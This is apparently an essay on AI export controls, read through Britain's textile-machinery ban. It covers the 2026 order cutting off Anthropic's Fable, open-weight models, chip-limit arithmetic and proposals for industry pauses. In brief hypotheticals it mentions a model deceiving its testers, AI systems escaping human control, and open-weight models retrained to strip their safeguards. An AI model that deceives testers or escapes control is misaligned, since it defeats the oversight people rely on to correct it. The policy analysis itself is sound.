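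Britain's machinery ban lasted 147 years partly because textile manufacturers believed they benefited from it. The June order had no such supporters among Fable's users. It cut off American customers as well as foreign ones, including people who used the model to defend computer systems. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, says the order hurt these defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Rozenshtein thought the government also had reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry.

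A central service is much easier to shut off than a trade in machines. Customs officers spent decades failing to stop the export of spinning frames, while Anthropic disabled every customer's access within hours. That ease also makes the power tempting to use. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that his bureau had not needed other departments' approval for the letter, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new releases.

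There are reasonable arguments for keeping such a power. A government may learn of a serious flaw within days of a release, while ordinary rulemaking would take months, and a temporary shutdown is easier to reverse than a cyberattack. Anthropic itself said the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear standards and a transparent process. A secret letter to one company gave its customers no warning and its competitors no rule to follow. It also gave foreign customers a reason to choose a supplier whose service Washington could not shut off, much as uncertainty over British licences had sent orders to Belgium.

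The United States has used its export powers to stop people from querying a model, but it has removed its only export rule specifically on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule had put some weights on the control list, though the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule on renting chips removed that entry.

### Models that anyone can download

Security measures and export orders can do little about an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights. RAND pointed out that guarding particular copies is pointless once a company has published a model. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted such models, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the practical reason that nobody can contain their distribution after release. In *The Wrong Lever*, the blogger adakonig criticizes the June order on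 the same grounds, because it could reach a model on Anthropic's servers but not an open-weight model like Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Open-weight models therefore reduce the value of secrecy. If the best one is six months behind the frontier, a thief who steals today's leading model gains only about six months before an open model gives everyone the same ability for free. The lead also varies by skill. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* (2026) reported that a Chinese model had matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests just as the June order ended. In cybersecurity, keeping the American model from foreigners would have achieved less than its general lead suggested.

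Published research also spreads training methods. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the architecture that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek later used to build their models. If Google had kept it secret, its rivals might have lost a year or two, but other researchers were working on the same problems and could have found something similar. Companies now publish much less about their best models. A company can benefit from this secrecy for a while, but it cannot stop a competitor from discovering the same method and publishing it.

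The best argument for restricting open-weight releases is that nobody can undo them. When Amazon found the bypass in Fable, Anthropic could change the safeguards for every user at once. A company that finds a flaw in its open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but people who want to misuse the old one will keep it. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, and no company monitors what they ask. This matters most for abilities that could cause mass harm. Attack Surface AI calls it plausible that models will soon improve as sharply in biology as Mythos did in cybersecurity, and defences against a new disease take longer to build than a software patch.

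National security officials have another reason to object to a company publishing its weights. Publication gives rivals the result of an expensive training run, including rivals that could not buy enough chips to do it themselves. It makes little sense to spend heavily on stopping chip smugglers and then let those rivals download an equally good model.

Opponents reply that one country cannot restrict what companies in another publish. If the United States had banned open-weight releases in 2025, Moonshot could still have published Kimi, and developers around the world would have had more reason to build on Chinese models. Open weights also let independent researchers look for flaws and hospitals run models without sending patients' records to another company. When Fable disappeared in June, a firm that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could keep working. Restricting open weights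 would make more people dependent on the few companies that can afford to train frontier models, and on the governments that can order those companies to shut the models off.

The case for restricting the publication of research is weaker. A single paper rarely gives someone a dangerous ability straight away, and other scientists need published work to check results and find safer methods. A company can reasonably keep a valuable technique to itself, but a government that tried to censor the whole field would have to judge thousands of papers. The Board of Trade had far fewer machines to license, and Huskisson complained that it could not judge many of them.

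For open-weight models, a sensible government would consider how much danger a new release adds to that of the models already available. Blocking a model no more dangerous than Kimi would deprive its users of a useful model and protect almost nobody. If testing showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and no public model could, delaying its release would be worthwhile even if another company released a comparable model a year later. Officials would have to do that testing before the release, because they could not withdraw the model afterwards the way Anthropic withdrew Fable.

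## Which differences between textile machinery and AI matter most?

AI models go out of date within months, while textile machinery changed much more slowly. French mills took 21 years to start using Crompton's mule, and many factories still worked hand-operated mules in the 1860s. Short delays are therefore far more valuable for AI than they were for textiles. A year's delay would hardly have helped Lancashire, but it can be worth having if it keeps a dangerous AI model out of circulation. However, a fixed limit on chips also loses its effect much sooner than a ban on spinning frames did.

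### What a few months can buy

The value of a delay depends on how far behind the rival already is and on what the leader wants to do with the time. Suppose the nearest rival needs L months to reach the leader's present level, and a new control adds d months. A leader that stops to deal with a problem then has L + d months before the rival catches up. If the problem takes T months to solve, the control determines whether the leader solves it in time only when T is longer than L but no longer than L + d.

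*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so anyone who downloads one is probably about as far behind. The six months already include any delay from existing chip controls.

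Suppose tighter controls added another six months, and an American company found that its newest model was deceiving its testers. If the company's engineers needed four months to fix the fault, they would finish in time even without the new controls. If they needed nine months, they would finish in time only because of the controls, and if they needed two years, the controls would not be enough. By contrast, six extra months would have lengthened France's wait for the mule by about 2 per cent, and Slater took nineteen months after landing in New York to make his first sale of yarn.

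The leader gains this time only if it stops or slows down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for AI companies to do this so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Even if the leader continues at full speed, other people still gain some time. Software companies, for example, could use the L + d months to fix weaknesses that a rival's model will eventually be able to find.

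The nearest rival may also be in the same country. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. The best score rose by 0.55 points a year, and the top ten models, which included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 points of one another, or little more than four months of progress. A company that paused on its own in late 2025 could have lost its lead to another American company before a foreign one, and export controls would not have slowed that American rival.

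Lead times can also change quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. These figures compare test scores, which are hard to convert into months, and they are too old to describe the present gap. But they are a reason not to assume that a six-month lead will last. If the leader paused and a rival's progress doubled in speed, the rival would close a six-month gap in three months.

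### Why a chip limit wears off

Each year, better algorithms and data let AI companies reach the same capability with something like a sixth of the compute they needed the year before. By contrast, nobody in 1770 could build a working water frame with a sixth of the metal that Arkwright had needed in 1769.

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. They modeled ability as C = k log F + b, where F is the number of operations used in training, k is how much ability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They took k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had used the same methods at several sizes within each family, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

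That figure is rough. Results for the three Llama families ranged from almost no improvement to a fiftyfold one. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the models with the best algorithms, they got a factor of nine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about three.

These rates can be used to calculate how long a chip limit delays a rival in reaching a given ability. If the rival has 1/R of the compute that a model needs today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the rival must wait log R / log g years. With a tenth of the compute and a sixfold annual fall, the wait is log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. The table gives the wait in months for other cases.

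| Rival's share of the compute needed today | Requirement falls threefold a year | Sixfold | Ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| A tenth | 25 | 15 | 13 |
| A hundredth | 50 | 31 | 25 |

Cutting the rival from a tenth of the compute to a hundredth would take an enormous effort at the borders and only double the wait. The rival's own chip production shortens the wait. If its compute doubled every year, the 15-month wait at a tenth of the compute would fall to 11 months.

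The calculation assumes that the rival learns the better methods by reading about them, stealing them or rediscovering them. A rival that learned only enough to cut its requirement threefold a year would wait 25 months instead of 15. Keeping training methods secret could therefore add ten months to the effect of the same chip limit, which is a good reason to treat secrecy and chip limits as a single policy.

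Anthropic has since provided evidence that good models need less compute than outsiders thought. In December 2026 its chief science officer published data on how the company's models had improved (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms.

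An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, about 29,000 of them could complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Huawei's site at Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, though DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, so the raw number can be misleading. Chip controls evidently cannot stop China from doing one training run of this size, but they can limit how many experiments its companies run beforehand and how many customers they serve afterwards. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

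The disclosure also worried people who want governments to agree to limit AI by monitoring chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one user called it very bad news for such agreements. Another replied that the figure need not apply to Anthropic's strongest models, and guessed that matching Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ operations even with the latest methods. The reply is reasonable, but the higher figure would only delay the problem by a year or two. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of that amount. If the requirement kept falling sixfold a year, a permitted run could produce a model as good as Fable 5 after 31 months. This is why the treaty would also restrict research on algorithms.

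A rival that reaches the leader's current level in 15 months will still be behind if the leader has advanced by then. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the rival's compute grows more slowly, the gap may widen even as the rival keeps reaching the leader's earlier levels of ability. A chip limit can therefore preserve a lead for years without keeping any particular ability from the rival for long.

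### Will AI models replace skilled researchers?

British textile know-how spread slowly because it travelled with skilled workers. If an AI model can work out why a training run is failing, or choose the next experiment, a country that has the model may no longer need to recruit someone like Samuel Slater.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

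In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that AI must be making the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast. A model's ability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute grew at its usual rate, progress in methods must have sped up two or three times to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of two or three, or four to nine times. Faster researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

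Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but Tadepalli's argument is about research compute, so both could be right.

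Neither side has shown that AI can supply a good researcher's judgement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude, supervised by people, led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. By that estimate, people still led most of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, said that no model could yet design and develop its own successor unaided.

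Anthropic evidently believes its know-how still matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would have had less reason to do this if a rival could get the same knowledge by asking a model.

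If automation continues, it will change which controls are worth having. Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A country with as many good researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute would progress about 35 per cent as fast. If AI did all the research, a country with a tenth of the chips would also have a tenth of the labour, because AI researchers run on chips, and it would progress only a tenth as fast. On these assumptions, chip controls become much more effective, because the rival can no longer make up for missing chips by training more people.

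If AI systems could do AI research, controls on people would matter less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough that a government could just about keep track of them. AI systems that do research would be easy to copy and much harder to find. Guarding model weights would matter more, because anyone who stole such a system would get both the technology and the expertise to improve it.

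### Commercial, military and safety aims

Parliament wanted British mills to sell more cloth than foreign ones, and a ban that let some machines through could still serve that aim reasonably well. The mule that reached Philadelphia in 1783 took no sales from Lancashire, because nobody in Philadelphia could assemble it. Even a few working mules would have taken only a few customers. The threat to British sales depended on the total number of foreign spindles, and customs officers reduced that number a little with each machine they stopped.

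Governments and companies defend AI controls for several reasons. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies must lead in developing and using AI. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes threats from rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control, and treats economic competitiveness as a further concern.

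Leaky chip controls can achieve much of what their supporters want against a rival state, because an army or economy that relies on AI needs enough chips to run many copies of its models. If controls keep out nine-tenths of the chips, the rival can run far fewer copies, and a smuggled server makes up very little of the difference. AI chips are like spindles in that quantity matters, but a model capable of shutting down a country's power grid could do great harm even if the rival had few chips.

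Terrorists who want help with a biological weapon need far less than a share of the world market. They need one capable model and enough chips to run it. If ten organisations each hold the weights of such a model, each has a 5 per cent chance of losing them in any year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks within a year is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. Within three years it is 79 per cent. A customs service that stopped 95 per cent of spinning frames would have been remarkably effective, but the same success rate would probably not keep a model from terrorists.

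These figures are invented, but they suggest that the number of copies matters as much as how well each one is guarded. With three holders instead of ten, the yearly risk falls to 14 per cent. If a leak is likely eventually, a more modest aim is to delay it, mainly to gain time to prepare vaccines, screen orders for dangerous DNA and repair software.

Export controls are least suited to the third threat, since the leader's own model might escape control. Slowing China would then help only indirectly, by letting American companies take more care without losing their lead. Abiri doubts they would take more care. Many people who stress the race with China use it to argue against safety rules, and Abiri thinks it makes no sense to give up lasting protection for an advantage that disappears within months.

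Pursuing a military lead can also make the safety problem worse. A state that expects a rival to gain an overwhelming advantage may rush its own work or attack the rival's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such sabotage already restrains the great powers. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react to the advantage Amodei wants for the United States. It also asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. People who defend chip controls on both military and safety grounds seldom answer these questions, although a lead big enough for one purpose may undermine the other.

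### What governments can see

The United States can enforce its export controls far better than Britain could. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* recounts that Britain's consul in Philadelphia once carried his reports to a British ship himself to keep American merchants from intercepting them. He had no way to threaten anyone in America, whereas foreign companies now go to great lengths to follow American export rules because they fear the penalties. The machines also differ. A carpenter could build a spinning jenny from materials in his shop, but chipmaking equipment contains thousands of parts, many of them advanced products from third countries, so a government that controls a few of the parts can hold up the whole machine.

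Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power and so many chips. Governments can also learn about them from bank records, intercepted messages and employees. Scher suggests paying people who report secret projects, as the American securities regulator does for financial fraud. The regulator gives informers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The act of 1696 likewise gave informers half of a £40 fine.

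Small experiments are harder to detect. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work at this scale fail in larger models, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. But a government that can count the chips at Horinger from satellite pictures may know no more about the work in a small laboratory than a port officer knew about a passenger's expertise in spinning.

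### Acting alone or together

Britain acted alone, and once Belgium could build the machines, the ban mostly redirected orders. American chip controls are already partly a joint effort, since they depend on the Netherlands and Taiwan, but they are directed against China. If China joined, L would become the lead time over the nearest developer outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped together, without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would need a couple of years to catch up. That might be enough time for the engineers who needed two years to fix a deceptive model, whereas six more months of chip controls would not be.

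Such an agreement would need much closer inspection than export controls do. Under the proposed treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would check how larger clusters were being used. Hindley's register of spinning machines was a more modest idea, and Parliament never tried it. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and lacks the political support it would need.

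AI companies have begun to discuss a weaker version among themselves. Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that each company stop at a series of common limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Each pause would last as long as the work it is meant to allow, which is sensible when nobody knows how many months it will take. Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training.

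Kaplan welcomed shared limits but doubted that a limit on loss was enough. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, because the company had improved them through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies under such a limit could keep improving their models with more reinforcement learning.
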